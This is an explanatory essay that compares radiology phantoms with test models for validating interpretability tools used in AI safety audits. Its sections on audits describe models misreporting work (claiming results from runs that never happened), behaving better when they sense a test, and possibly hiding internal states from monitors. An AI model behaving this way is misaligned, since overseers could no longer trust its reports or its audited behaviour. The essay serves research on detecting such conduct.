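# What imaging phantoms teach about validating interpretability tools before trusting them on real models

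## Phantoms, interpretability tools and safety audits

An imaging phantom is an object with known contents that hospital physicists scan in place of a patient. It may be a plastic cylinder of water, a block with holes of exact diameters, or a life-size chest with artificial tumours in its lungs. Its builder recorded what went into it, so anyone can compare the scanner's image with that record. Manufacturers, hospitals and regulators use phantoms to calibrate scanners, catch faults, and test the algorithms that turn raw measurements into images.

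AI researchers now test interpretability tools in a similar way. These tools read or alter the internal activity of an AI model to explain or predict its behaviour. To find out whether a tool works, researchers build a test model, deliberately put something in it, such as a secret or a bad habit, and then apply the tool to it. Developers also use these tools in safety audits, which look for hidden or unintended behaviour in a model, usually before release. Nobody has planted anything in the model under audit or has a list of what it contains. How far success on a test model justifies trust in an audit is an open problem, and radiologists have worked on their own version of it, with phantoms and patients, for decades.

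### Why radiology uses phantoms

Ground truth is what is really there, known independently of the tool under test. It is scarce for living patients. A pathologist may measure a tumour after a surgeon removes it, but such checks cover a small part of the body, mostly in people whose scans already looked suspicious. Computed tomography (CT) also uses ionising radiation, which slightly raises the risk of cancer, so a physicist cannot scan a volunteer fifty times to compare fifty settings. A phantom can be scanned any number of times, does not breathe, and can be moved between hospitals.

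IEEE's overview *Imaging phantoms* describes the basic procedure. The phantom holds materials whose relevant properties are accurately known and stable over time. The operator scans it under fixed conditions and compares the output with the reference values, which exposes any systematic error. A phantom has to match human tissue only in the respects that matter to the scanner. An X-ray phantom must absorb X-rays as tissue does, but its texture is irrelevant. X-ray absorption is in turn irrelevant in an ultrasound phantom, which must scatter sound as tissue does.

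There are four main kinds.

- A *uniform phantom* contains a single material. The usual example is a cylinder of water. CT images use the Hounsfield scale, on which water is 0 and air is −1000, so every point in the water should read 0 and any shading or speckle is an error of the scanner or the algorithm.
- A *geometric phantom* contains simple shapes of known size and position. The one that the American College of Radiology uses to accredit MRI scanners has inserts for geometric accuracy, spatial resolution, slice thickness and signal-to-noise ratio, according to IEEE.
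- An *anthropomorphic phantom* copies the shape and internal structure of a human body part. A chest phantom, for instance, has ribs, lungs and branching vessels, and researchers can place artificial nodules of known diameter among them.
- A *digital phantom* exists only as data. Lawrence Shepp and Benjamin Logan published the best-known one in 1974, a slice through a head made of ten ellipses.

Digital phantoms offer the most complete ground truth, since a researcher can compare the algorithm's image with the original at every point. They have also become much more lifelike. In 2000 George Xu and two students at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute built VIP-Man, a whole-body phantom with more than 3.7 billion volume elements, from images of a cadaver. But a digital phantom needs a simulated scanner, and any mistake in the simulation carries over into the test.

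### How CT makes an image

A CT scanner sends X-rays through the body from hundreds of angles and measures how much of each beam comes out the other side. If a beam enters with intensity I₀ and leaves with intensity I, then −ln(I/I₀) is the total attenuation along its path, meaning the sum of how strongly each bit of tissue weakened it. Reconstruction calculates the attenuation at each point from many of these totals, and those values form the image. The three families of reconstruction algorithm differ in how far a result on a phantom can be extended to other objects.

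*Filtered back projection* was the standard method for decades. It spreads each reading evenly back along the line it came from. Where many lines cross at a dense spot, the contributions add up to an image of the spot surrounded by haze. To cancel the haze, the algorithm filters every view before spreading the readings back. The filter strengthens fine detail but also noise, so low-dose images made this way look grainy. The method is nearly linear, meaning that the image of two objects together is very nearly the sum of their separate images. A physicist can therefore measure how a thin wire blurs in a phantom and use the result to calculate how other shapes will blur.

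*Iterative reconstruction* starts from a trial image, calculates the measurements that this image would have produced, compares them with the real ones and corrects the image, round after round. In a common form, it looks for the image x that makes

(y − Ax)ᵀW(y − Ax) + βR(x)

as small as possible. Here y stands for the measurements, A for the simulated scanner and W for weights that favour the more reliable readings. R is a penalty on images that look implausibly rough, and β sets its strength. The penalty suppresses noise and so allows a lower dose. It usually costs the method its linearity too: a faint lesion may be smoothed away with the noise while a bright one of the same size survives. A good result on a bright insert then leaves the faint lesion undecided.

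*Deep-learning reconstruction* uses a neural network trained on examples rather than programmed with written rules. The examples are typically noisy scans paired with cleaner versions of the same scans, and the network produces images that resemble the clean ones. What it does to a given object depends partly on what the examples contained, so it may reconstruct a cylinder with plastic rods better or worse than a patient's liver at the same dose.

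### What interpretability tools read

A language model handles text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. For every token, it computes a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then adjusts one layer at a time. These lists are the model's activations. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for every possible next token. Anyone with a copy of the model can record the activations exactly. But Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that, although activations carry rich information about a model's computations, they are opaque to a human reader as raw numbers.

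Six kinds of tool come up repeatedly in the research on audits.

| Tool | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | An activation | A score for one property chosen in advance |
| Sparse autoencoder | An activation | A short list of active features and their strengths |
| Activation oracle | Activations from a stretch of text, and a question | An answer in ordinary language |
| Natural-language autoencoder | An activation | A free-form description in ordinary language |
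| Logit lens | An activation from an intermediate layer | The words that this activation favours |
| Steering | A direction and a strength, applied while the model runs | Changed behaviour |

A probe is a simple classifier. Researchers collect a model's activations on texts that have some property and on texts that lack it, then fit a weighted sum of the activations that separates the two groups. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, used this method to find signs that a model treats its situation as a test. A probe covers only the property researchers chose to look for, and it can pick up something that merely accompanies that property, such as the stiff wording of test questions.

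A sparse autoencoder, which needs no such list of properties, is a network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few features from a stock of many thousands. The features have no names, so another language model usually labels each one after reading passages in which the feature was active. The label can be wrong even if the feature is real. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the 15 most active features, with their descriptions, for each token the agent selected.

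Activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders both produce prose. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, so an auditor can ask it, for example, whether the model is withholding something. A natural-language autoencoder takes no questions and consists of two models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into a description, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for a close match. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that the method relies on reconstruction because nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can directly check a description of it. Reconstruction is an imperfect substitute for that check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the training does not explicitly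 reward descriptions for being faithful or even readable, although they found that the descriptions grew more informative as training went on.

The logit lens takes much less compute. It applies the model's final step to an activation from partway through the model, skipping the remaining layers. A word that ranks high in the result but never appears in the output can be a clue to something the model represents but does not write.

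Steering alters a model's activations while it runs. A researcher might average the activations on prompts that look like tests, subtract the average activations on prompts that look like real use, and treat the difference as a direction for "this is a test". Adding a multiple of that direction to the activations should strengthen the representation, and subtracting a multiple should weaken it. The researcher then observes the model's behaviour, which helps to show whether the direction affects it.

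### How developers use the tools in audits

Most of a safety audit is black-box work, which uses only a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the testing report it published with its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes an example. Two investigator agents, which are AI agents that conduct an audit with a given set of tools, each worked through about 2,100 scenarios with Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic scored the conversations for dozens of kinds of behaviour. Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently clever model could fool such tests by hiding its intent or its capabilities, so the company added white-box tools, which use the model's internals.

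The white-box analysis began with transcripts that behavioural monitoring had flagged as concerning, most of them from an early snapshot of the model. A Claude-based investigator with access to a natural-language autoencoder read these and looked for places where the model's internal representations differed from what it had written. Claude then grouped the findings into patterns, and people reviewed the groups. The patterns included leaving out a caveat that the model represented as important, acting as though a hidden grader were checking the work, and treating the user as having approved an action when they had not.

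Some of these readings can be partly checked against the record. In one coding session, the model had no means of running code, yet it wrote that its second strategy "wins decisively" in its runs. The autoencoder's descriptions at those tokens referred to an experiment that never took place. The transcript alone is enough to show that the claim was false, but the tool's reading also implies that the model represented the claim as false while writing it, which the transcript cannot confirm. In an earlier case, the readings led to evidence outside the tool. According to Anthropic, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and natural-language autoencoders helped researchers find the training data responsible, which people can read directly.

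The most common white-box question in the 2026 cards is whether the model privately recognises that it is being tested, and there is no such outside evidence for the answer. Researchers call this evaluation awareness or test awareness. The term need not imply a mind; Abdelnabi and Salem say that they use "aware" loosely, for what a model's responses suggest. This matters because an audit would be misleading if the model behaved better under test than in use. In Anthropic's emotional-support scenario, Mythos 5.1 talked for many simulated months with a dependent user and handled it well, repeatedly pointing the user towards friends and a therapist. Nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, but at several points the autoencoder's output described it as a scored exercise. Much later, the model's visible reasoning included a brief mention that it might be in a roleplay or a consistency test.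 This gives the autoencoder's reading some support but does not establish what the earlier activations contained.

Anthropic now measures how often interpretability readouts connect a model's awareness of being tested to its choices in safety audits. It released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, on November 9, 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the results from their system card. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readouts connect test awareness to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus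 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

No transcript has a known correct score to check these figures against. The rise from 32% to 43% may reflect a change in the models or in how well the tools read them, since a natural-language autoencoder starts from copies of the model it describes, and each new model therefore needs a new one. Missed cases are as serious a problem as false alarms. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a white-box rate of about 29% and suggests that behaviour in the other 71% of scenarios is a more reliable signal. That holds only if the tool misses few real cases. If it raised no false alarms but caught just half of the real cases, another 29% of the transcripts would be test-aware but undetected, and they would make up about two fifths of the supposedly reliable group.

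Steering is a less direct method, in which auditors weaken the model's representation of being tested, repeat the audit and see whether behaviour gets worse. Anthropic did this in a February 2026 card, using behavioural audits and tests of deception, sycophancy and biology knowledge. According to the summary in *Evaluation Awareness*, suppressing test awareness and related representations in Mythos Preview made the model more willing to cooperate with misuse and with harmful system prompts. Deception and power-seeking changed little, and misaligned behaviour stayed below the level of two earlier models without steering. Cooperation with misuse may have increased because the model behaves better when it represents a situation as a test, but the intervention could also have weakened refusals in general. Separating these explanations requires a comparison with steering along unrelated directions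 at equal strength.

Anthropic also uses internal readings for other judgements in its cards. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware, while taking some reckless or destructive actions, that they are transgressive. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

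### The comparison with radiology, and its limits

An interpretability tool corresponds to a reconstruction algorithm, since both turn numbers people can't read into something they can interpret. A test model corresponds to a phantom, and an unmodified model, with nothing implanted for the test, corresponds to a patient. The parallel is an inference from how the two kinds of test are built, and it works best for the newest methods in each field. Deep-learning reconstructions can produce clean, natural-looking images that are wrong, and natural-language autoencoders can produce fluent descriptions that are wrong, and these errors may look no different from correct outputs.

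The comparison is inexact because the physics differs. CT data are noisy in a way that activations are not, but a known equation connects the data to the tissue. No equation connects activations to a statement such as "the model treats this as a test". The target is also less definite, because researchers have to decide what counts as test awareness before they can measure it, whereas the density of a nodule is a physical quantity.

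Patients also share an anatomy. Hearts and livers vary, but within limits that physicians know well, so one chest phantom can represent many chests. There is less assurance that AI models will resemble one another. A new model may differ from its predecessor in size, architecture and training, and a feature that researchers located in the older model may have moved or split. Past validation therefore gives less reason to trust an interpretability tool on a new model than to trust an imaging algorithm on a new patient.

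The most serious difference is that a model may have learned to behave differently when its input suggests a test, whereas a tumour does not become harder to see because a radiologist is looking for it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs in an environment designed to tempt it, but in 7% when an added line said that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1 the same line made almost no difference, 57% against 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single environment, and the author calls it very tentative. It also covers only outward behaviour, so it doesn't show whether a model could hide anything from a tool that reads activations. If a model could, the tool would fail most often on the models that an audit most needs to catch, and validating the tool on a test model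 with no such tendency would not reveal the problem.

In other respects, AI researchers are far better off than radiologists. They can copy a model and run the copies thousands of times from the same starting point without harming a patient. Karvonen and colleagues sampled 30 responses to each prompt, changed a detail of the prompt and sampled again to see whether the detail mattered. They caution that the true causes of a model's behaviour are still usually unknown, and they treat the measured effects of their edits as the ground truth, rather than the explanations built on those effects. Researchers can also train a chosen behaviour into a copy of a released model, producing what the field calls a model organism. The nearest equivalent in radiology is inserting a simulated lesion into a patient's stored scan data. That leaves the patient's own anatomy unchanged, but training a behaviour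 into a model may also change other things about it.

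## Stating the claim and what a phantom test can prove about it

The claim "this tool works" is too vague to test. Before running a test, researchers need to write down which tool they mean, who will read its output, what kind of model they will use it on, what question it should answer, and what decision will follow from the answer.

Suppose a company wants to use a natural-language autoencoder to look for test awareness. It might make the testable claim that an AI agent reading the autoencoder's descriptions will flag at least 80% of the conversations that the model treats as tests, and at most 5% of the others. It would add that the claim covers models of the same size and training method as the one it is about to release, and that auditors will discount the good behaviour they saw if the agent flags more than a tenth of the audit conversations. These figures are invented. How the company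 uses the results determines which errors are serious. False alarms are tolerable if the tool supplies leads for people to check, but missed cases matter far more if a lack of flags helps to clear a model for release.

Radiologists have formalised this habit. *Delivering a Quantitative Imaging Agenda* describes the work of the Quantitative Imaging Biomarkers Alliance, which the Radiological Society of North America set up. The Alliance's committees write documents called Profiles, which standardise the steps needed to meet a performance claim, meaning a stated accuracy and reproducibility. Each committee begins by identifying what could make its measurement wrong or variable.

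Interpretability has no such institution, but some researchers want similar discipline. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) argues that a paper making a causal claim should list its assumptions, test at least one, and state how its conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. Fixing the claim in advance also helps researchers avoid misreading their results. *Pando: a controlled benchmark for interpretability methods* describes a large set of test models, discussed below. In it, a researcher who helped build the set admits that on several occasions they tuned a tool's prompts until the prompts seemed to work on the test examples. It then turned out that the researcher had looked only at the favourable part of the output, or that the result was not statistically significant.

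### Four claims of rising strength

The weakest useful claim is that a tool detects a concept, meaning that its output differs between situations that have some property and situations that lack it. Researchers can check this on examples they did not use to build the tool. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusal to show how little follows from such a result. A model's activations at some layer may predict whether it will refuse a request even if that layer plays no part in producing the refusal, because an earlier layer may hold some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite evidence that models encode linguistic properties their training task does not require.

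To claim that a tool has identified the cause of a behaviour, researchers have to intervene on the activations it flags, for example by steering. Even then, according to Joshi and colleagues, a change in the refusal rate shows only that the intervention affects refusal under the conditions tested. It does not establish that the researchers have found the refusal mechanism, or that the effect will survive a new jailbreak. Hu and colleagues give an example from neuroscience. Suddenly silencing a certain region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its singing at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the song recovers. The sudden silencing had disturbed downstream circuits. Language models can also compensate when researchers disable one component, with later components sometimes taking over part of its work. The measured effect therefore depends on the rest of the system as well as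 on the part researchers changed.

A claim that a tool finds hidden behaviour is harder to support, because the auditor does not know what to look for. The way an experiment is scored can obscure this difficulty. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested activation oracles and steering with an investigator that had to guess the implanted behaviour without being told it. For the logit lens, they skipped the guess and measured how much weight the lens gave to words related to the behaviour. A high score shows that relevant words are present, which is a form of detection, but it does not show that an auditor would pick them out from all the others.

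The strongest claim is that a tool's silence shows there is nothing to find. It depends on the miss rate, and on how common hidden behaviour was to begin with. Suppose that one model in five has a hidden behaviour, and that the tool catches 90% of these and raises a false alarm on 10% of the rest. After a silent result, the chance of a hidden behaviour is

(0.20 × 0.10) / (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.90) ≈ 3%.

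If the tool catches 90% of hidden behaviours in test models but only 40% in unmodified ones, the same negative result leaves a 14% chance that the behaviour is present, not far below the original 20%. The catch rate also covers only the kinds of behaviour that somebody thought to implant. A tool that reliably finds secret words might miss a model that writes worse code for certain customers, so a negative result would be very weak evidence that the model doesn't do this.

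### Necessary and sufficient tests

A necessary test is one that any tool fit for the purpose would pass, so a failure counts heavily against the tool. A sufficient test is one that only a fit tool would pass, so a pass justifies trust. Real tests come close to these ideals at best. (Interpretability researchers also use the words in another sense. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, a part of a model is necessary for a behaviour if removing it disrupts the behaviour, and sufficient if it can preserve the behaviour alone. That concerns the model's parts rather than the test of a tool.)

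Two numbers determine how much a test can show: the share of reliable tools that pass it, and the share of unreliable tools that pass it too. "Reliable" here means reliable on unmodified models, which is what the auditor cares about. Suppose a researcher begins with a 30% belief that a tool is reliable. Reliable tools pass the test 95% of the time, and unreliable ones pass 60% of the time because the test is fairly easy. By Bayes' rule, the belief after a pass is

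(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.60) = 0.285 / 0.705 ≈ 40%.

After a failure it is

(0.30 × 0.05) / (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.40) = 0.015 / 0.295 ≈ 5%.

The table gives the same calculation for other pass rates, always starting from 30%.

| Reliable tools that pass | Unreliable tools that pass | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 40% | 5% |
| 95% | 10% | 80% | 2% |
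| 60% | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| 60% | 10% | 72% | 16% |

Reliable tools almost always pass the easy test in the top row, so a failure nearly rules a tool out. A tool that passes is still more likely to be unreliable than reliable. If unreliable tools instead pass only 10% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the tool is reliable to 80%.

The lower two rows describe a damaged test model, on which even reliable tools fail 40% of the time. This could happen if the training that implanted the behaviour also garbled the activations that the tool reads. If unreliable tools pass just as often as reliable ones, belief that the tool is reliable stays at 30% whether it passes or fails. If unreliable tools rarely pass, the damage mainly weakens negative results. A pass still raises that belief considerably, but a failure lowers it to 16% instead of 2%.

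Repeating an easy test helps less when the test models share a weakness. Four passes on the test in the top row would raise belief that the tool is reliable from 30% to about 73% if the tests were independent, meaning that an unreliable tool's chance of passing one did not depend on its results on the others. But four test models built the same way may share the same weakness. If an unreliable tool that passes one would pass them all, belief stays at 40% however many the researcher adds.

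### How MRI methods agreed in phantoms and disagreed in brains

Radiology has a well-documented case of this problem. An MRI scanner's strong magnetic field lines up some of the hydrogen nuclei in the body. A radio pulse tips their combined magnetisation away from the field, and T1 is the time constant of its recovery. T1 differs between tissues, so physicists hoped to use it as an objective measure that would mean the same in every hospital. But published values for the brain's white matter at the same field strength ran from 690 to 1150 milliseconds, a far wider range than biology could explain.

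In 2012, Stikov, Levesque and colleagues, in *Validation of T1 Mapping Techniques*, compared three ways of measuring T1:

- *Inversion recovery*, the slow reference method, turns the magnetisation upside down and measures it after several different delays.
- *Look-Locker* also starts with an inversion, but samples the recovery repeatedly with weak pulses.
- *Variable flip angle*, which is fast, sends pulses in quick succession, tips the magnetisation by a different angle in each scan, and calculates T1 from how the signal changes with the angle.

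The phantoms held water with manganese chloride and table salt added to match grey and white matter in T1, T2 (a second relaxation time) and electrical conductivity. In the white-matter phantom, the three methods gave T1 values between 807 and 863 milliseconds, a spread of about 7%. Stikov and colleagues then applied the same protocol to ten healthy people aged 22 to 32. Across all ten, the white-matter values peaked at 735 milliseconds with Look-Locker, 825 with inversion recovery and 1037 with variable flip angle. The highest and lowest peaks differed by 302 milliseconds, more than a third of the reference value. The differences between methods were larger than the differences between people, so the volunteers' anatomy could not account for them.

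Finding the cause took over a decade. Researchers first suspected two imperfections of the scan. The radio field is uneven inside the head, so the actual tipping angle differs from the intended one, and the map that scanners use to correct for this may be wrong. Scanners also try to destroy leftover magnetisation between pulses, a step called spoiling, but may not destroy all of it. In *T1 Mapping*, Boudreau, Stikov and Pike simulated both faults in 2013 for a tissue with a true T1 of 825.5 milliseconds. The simulated T1 was too low with Look-Locker and too high with variable flip angle, as in the volunteers, but barely changed with inversion recovery. They suggested that water diffuses unevenly along the fibres of white matter, which could make spoiling less complete there than in a phantom.

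Later experiments pointed to a different explanation, called magnetisation transfer. Some of the hydrogen in tissue belongs to large molecules. Its signal fades within microseconds, too fast for the scanner to record, but this hydrogen exchanges magnetisation with the surrounding water and so changes how the water recovers. The size of the effect depends on the strength and timing of the radio pulses, which differ between methods. Doped water contains no large molecules, so the effect doesn't occur in the phantom.

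Teixeira, Neji and colleagues (2019), in *Controlled saturation magnetization transfer*, scanned three volunteers on machines from three manufacturers, using several sets of tipping angles. On one machine, using a different set of angles changed the white-matter T1 by up to 18.3%. Making the spoiling uniform improved agreement between manufacturers but did not reduce that 18.3%. When the team also adjusted the pulses to disturb the large molecules equally in every scan, the largest change on any machine fell to 4.0%. Assländer and Flassbeck (2025), in *Magnetization transfer explains most of the T1 variability in the MRI literature*, simulated 25 published methods. A model with one recovery time predicted that the methods would agree, as they do in doped water. With models that included magnetization transfer, they explained up to 62% of the spread in published values, and 70% of the spread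 in their own scans of one volunteer.

If water in tissue recovers along a curve with more than one time constant, the tissue has no single T1 for the methods to measure. Each method fits one number to that curve and weights the curve's parts differently. Assländer and Flassbeck even question whether inversion recovery should be the reference method. The phantom's builders gave it a single true T1, and the three methods' agreement in the phantom was real. An interpretability test can go wrong in a similar way. Researchers who implant a behaviour know exactly what the tool should report, but the corresponding thing in an unmodified model may be several loosely related tendencies, and two tools could each report a different mixture of them.

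The case also shows how hard it is to choose which properties of a patient a phantom should reproduce. Stikov and colleagues carefully matched three properties but did not include the one that turned out to matter most. Assländer and Flassbeck suggest using gels with a semi-solid component, such as cross-linked bovine serum albumin, but a designer could make that improvement only after measurements in people had revealed the problem.

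An international challenge later asked research groups to follow one published inversion-recovery protocol on a standard phantom. In *Phantom Results of the ISMRM Joint RRSG–qMRSG Reproducibility Challenge on T1 mapping*, Boudreau, Karakuzu and colleagues report 41 datasets, with errors under 10% for T1 values in the range of the human brain. The final account, *Repeat it without me* (2024), adds scans of people. Results varied between groups by 6.1% on average in phantoms and by 5.9% in the genu, a bundle of white matter at the front of the brain, but by 16% in the cortex. Agreement in the phantom therefore carried over to one part of the brain but not to another. Even in the genu, agreement between groups doesn't show that their T1 values were correct, because they all used the same method and would share any error that magnetization transfer introduces.

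The phantoms are still useful. *Multi-site, multi-platform comparison of MRI T1 measurement using the system phantom* covers 27 scanners and reports that, even in a phantom, variable flip angle deviated from the reference values substantially more than inversion recovery did. A hospital whose scanner shows large errors on such a simple object has good reason to fix them before scanning anyone. Doped water worked well as a necessary test of T1 methods, but it was a mistake to treat it as a sufficient one.

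### Pando's planted decision rules

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) relies on the value of a necessary test. It examines whether white-box tools help an auditor predict a model's decisions better than questions and answers alone. Earlier comparisons suffered from what it calls the elicitation confounder. If a model reveals its secret when asked in the right way, a white-box tool may appear to succeed only because it prompted the auditor to ask.

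The researchers therefore controlled what reasons, if any, the models would give. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B-instruct, a small language model from Google, to make yes-or-no decisions in one of three scenarios: buying a car, choosing a film, or violating a safety policy. Each input lists ten fields, such as a car's brand, mileage and price. The answer follows a randomly drawn decision tree that uses one to four of these fields. A one-field rule might be "yes if the year is 2010 or earlier". The researchers kept only models that followed their rule at least 95% of the time. A third of the models learned to give the true reason after each answer, a third to give a false reason based on unrelated fields, and a third to give only the answer.

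For each model, an AI agent saw ten randomly chosen inputs with the model's answers, plus the output of at most one tool on those inputs. GPT-5.1 wrote the rule it inferred, and GPT-4.1 applied that rule to 90 new inputs. The score is the percentage of the model's decisions that the agent predicted correctly. The table shows averages over all scenarios and rule sizes, with margins of error of about two points.

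| Information beyond the ten examples | No reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own stated reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the models for their reasons worked best when the reasons they gave were true. Otherwise, only gradients and relevance patching helped. Gradients estimate how much a small change in each part of the input would shift the balance between yes and no, and relevance patching refines the same idea. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, which is meant to map the chain of features leading to an answer, gave no reliable benefit.

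Even the gains from relevance patching are modest. Zhong and colleagues also ran a program that searched for decision trees consistent with the ten examples, without using any model internals. Because its designers had built in the fact that the rule was a tree, it reached 78.5% on the models with false reasons, close to relevance patching's 78.7%. Relevance patching had a clearer advantage in identifying which fields mattered. On models trained without reasons, it improved the score for identifying fields by 16.8 points and the score for predicting decisions by 4.7 points. Agents often named the right fields but got the numerical cut-offs wrong.

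A short piece of mathematics in the paper sets a ceiling on what any tool can add. Let D be the ten examples, V the model's stated reason, X a new input, Y the model's decision on it and W the tool's output. The best possible accuracy with the tool can exceed the best possible accuracy without it by at most

√(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X)),

where I is the information that W carries about Y beyond everything else the auditor has, measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. If W carries 0.02 nats, no auditor can gain more than ten points from it, however skilled. If it carries none, nobody can gain anything.

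To see why most tools failed, the team used each tool's output to score every field, then examined what the scores depended on. Whether a field belonged to the planted rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in scores for relevance patching, but only about 2% for the logit lens, where the field's identity accounted for 47%. The lens picked up that the text was about a car's brand or its price, whether or not the model used either to decide. In terms of the four claims, it could detect the concept but gave almost no help in naming the cause.

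### When failure on an easy test predicts failure in an audit

Zhong and colleagues accept that success on Pando does not guarantee success on harder tasks. They put more weight on failure, arguing that methods which struggle in such a favourable, simplified setting are unlikely to succeed in a real audit, which is harder. *Pando: a controlled benchmark for interpretability methods* likewise recommends using the benchmark as a sanity check and treating its negative results as more reliable than its positive ones.

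The argument assumes that nearly every reliable tool would pass, but that is true only if the test model is easier than a real one in every respect that affects the tool. A simpler object can be harder for a particular method. An MRI method that separately estimates the water and the large molecules would probably give unstable answers in plain water, which has no large molecules, although it might be the better method for a brain.

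Pando's models are clearly easier in several respects. Each rule uses at most four fields, all named in the input, and training did not teach the models to conceal activity from a white-box tool. But the agent had to work from only ten random examples, whereas a real auditor would choose its own questions. With four-field rules, every tool scored between 57% and 61%, so the test barely separates good tools from bad ones at that level.

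The sparse autoencoders may have been at a disadvantage because they came from a public collection that other researchers had trained on Google's original models, before anyone planted the rules. If a planted rule relies on a direction that the original model hardly used, the autoencoder may have no feature for it. A developer preparing an audit could instead train an autoencoder on the model it is about to release. *Pando: a controlled benchmark for interpretability methods* acknowledges the lack of tuning and attributes it mainly to cost and to keeping the comparison fair. It adds that other studies do the same and that auditors may also have to work with undertrained tools. The team tried more than five variants. It also measured the autoencoders' signals directly, without GPT-5.1 as the reader, and found that they separated relevant from irrelevant fields no better than chance. This makes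 it unlikely that the autoencoders did poorly because the agent misread them, but a tuned autoencoder might still do better.

Circuit tracing produced so much output that the researchers had to filter and cut it to about 200,000 tokens to fit GPT-5.1's limit. Circuit tracing's poor score may partly reflect what they cut, or the difficulty of reading what was left.

The logit lens result is open to a different doubt, because the released Pando models had lost some general ability. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) reported this loss in *How to train your model organism* and used a gentler method to retrain 80 of the models with the same rules. The more a model's general ability improved, the more the logit lens tended to improve at recovering its rule. Changes in general ability accounted for a quarter of the variation in the lens's gains, but only about 1% of the variation in the gains for gradients.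 This correlation does not show that the lens would beat the ten examples on an undamaged model. It does make the damaged-model rows of the probability table somewhat more relevant to the lens, but it does not change the interpretation of the result for gradients.

Szablewski and colleagues, however, found that standard ways of implanting a behaviour often make it easier to read than more realistic training does, which supports the idea that test models make interpretability tools look better than they are. But their main results come from tools that compare a trained model with its original, a comparison in which narrow training leaves conspicuous traces. None of the tools in Pando makes that comparison, so they had less chance to benefit from those traces.

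Pando's positive result should be read with similar care. Each field in its inputs occupies its own few words, which makes gradient scores easy to add up. A hidden motive in a real model may depend on the tone of a whole conversation rather than on particular words. The benchmark also does not include the activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders that audits now use, so it provides no direct evidence about them.

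The experiment supports a fairly narrow conclusion about sparse autoencoders: one trained on an earlier version of a small model, with automatic labels and ten random examples, does not help an AI agent predict the model's decisions. An auditor who plans to work that way should expect little from the tool. The failure is weaker evidence for an auditor who can train the autoencoder on the model under audit. If 95% of reliable tools would pass the test without that training, and 10% of unreliable ones would, the failure lowers a 30% belief that the tool is reliable to 2%. If only 60% of reliable tools would pass, the belief falls to 16%.

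## Choosing or building test models with known contents

Several doubts about Pando concern its models rather than the tools. Anyone building a test model must trade complete knowledge of its contents against resemblance to the models auditors examine. The table lists the main options, starting with the most controlled.

| Test object | What its builders know | What is artificial |
|---|---|---|
| Program compiled into a transformer | The purpose of every weight | A compiler wrote the weights, most of which are zero |
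| Network trained to follow a known circuit | Which component carries out which step | A very small network with a single task and a prescribed layout |
| Synthetic activations | Every feature, and when it is active | Numbers from a formula, with no model and no language behind them |
| Language model with an implanted behaviour | The training data, and the behaviour if someone has checked it | Narrow extra training on text written for the purpose |

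### Programs compiled into transformers

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár et al., 2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a working transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer's attention layers move information between tokens, and the layers in between process each token on its own. The programmer writes in RASP, a small language whose operations roughly match what these two types of layer can do.

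One example program calculates, at every position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. For the input "x a c x", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiler breaks the program into steps and works out which values each step can produce. It turns the check for whether a token is an x into a block that handles single tokens, turns the averaging into an attention block, and places the blocks in a workable order. It gives every variable a separate part of the activation. In the finished model, an activation is 14 numbers long. Twelve encode the input, one records whether the token is an x, and one holds the running fraction.

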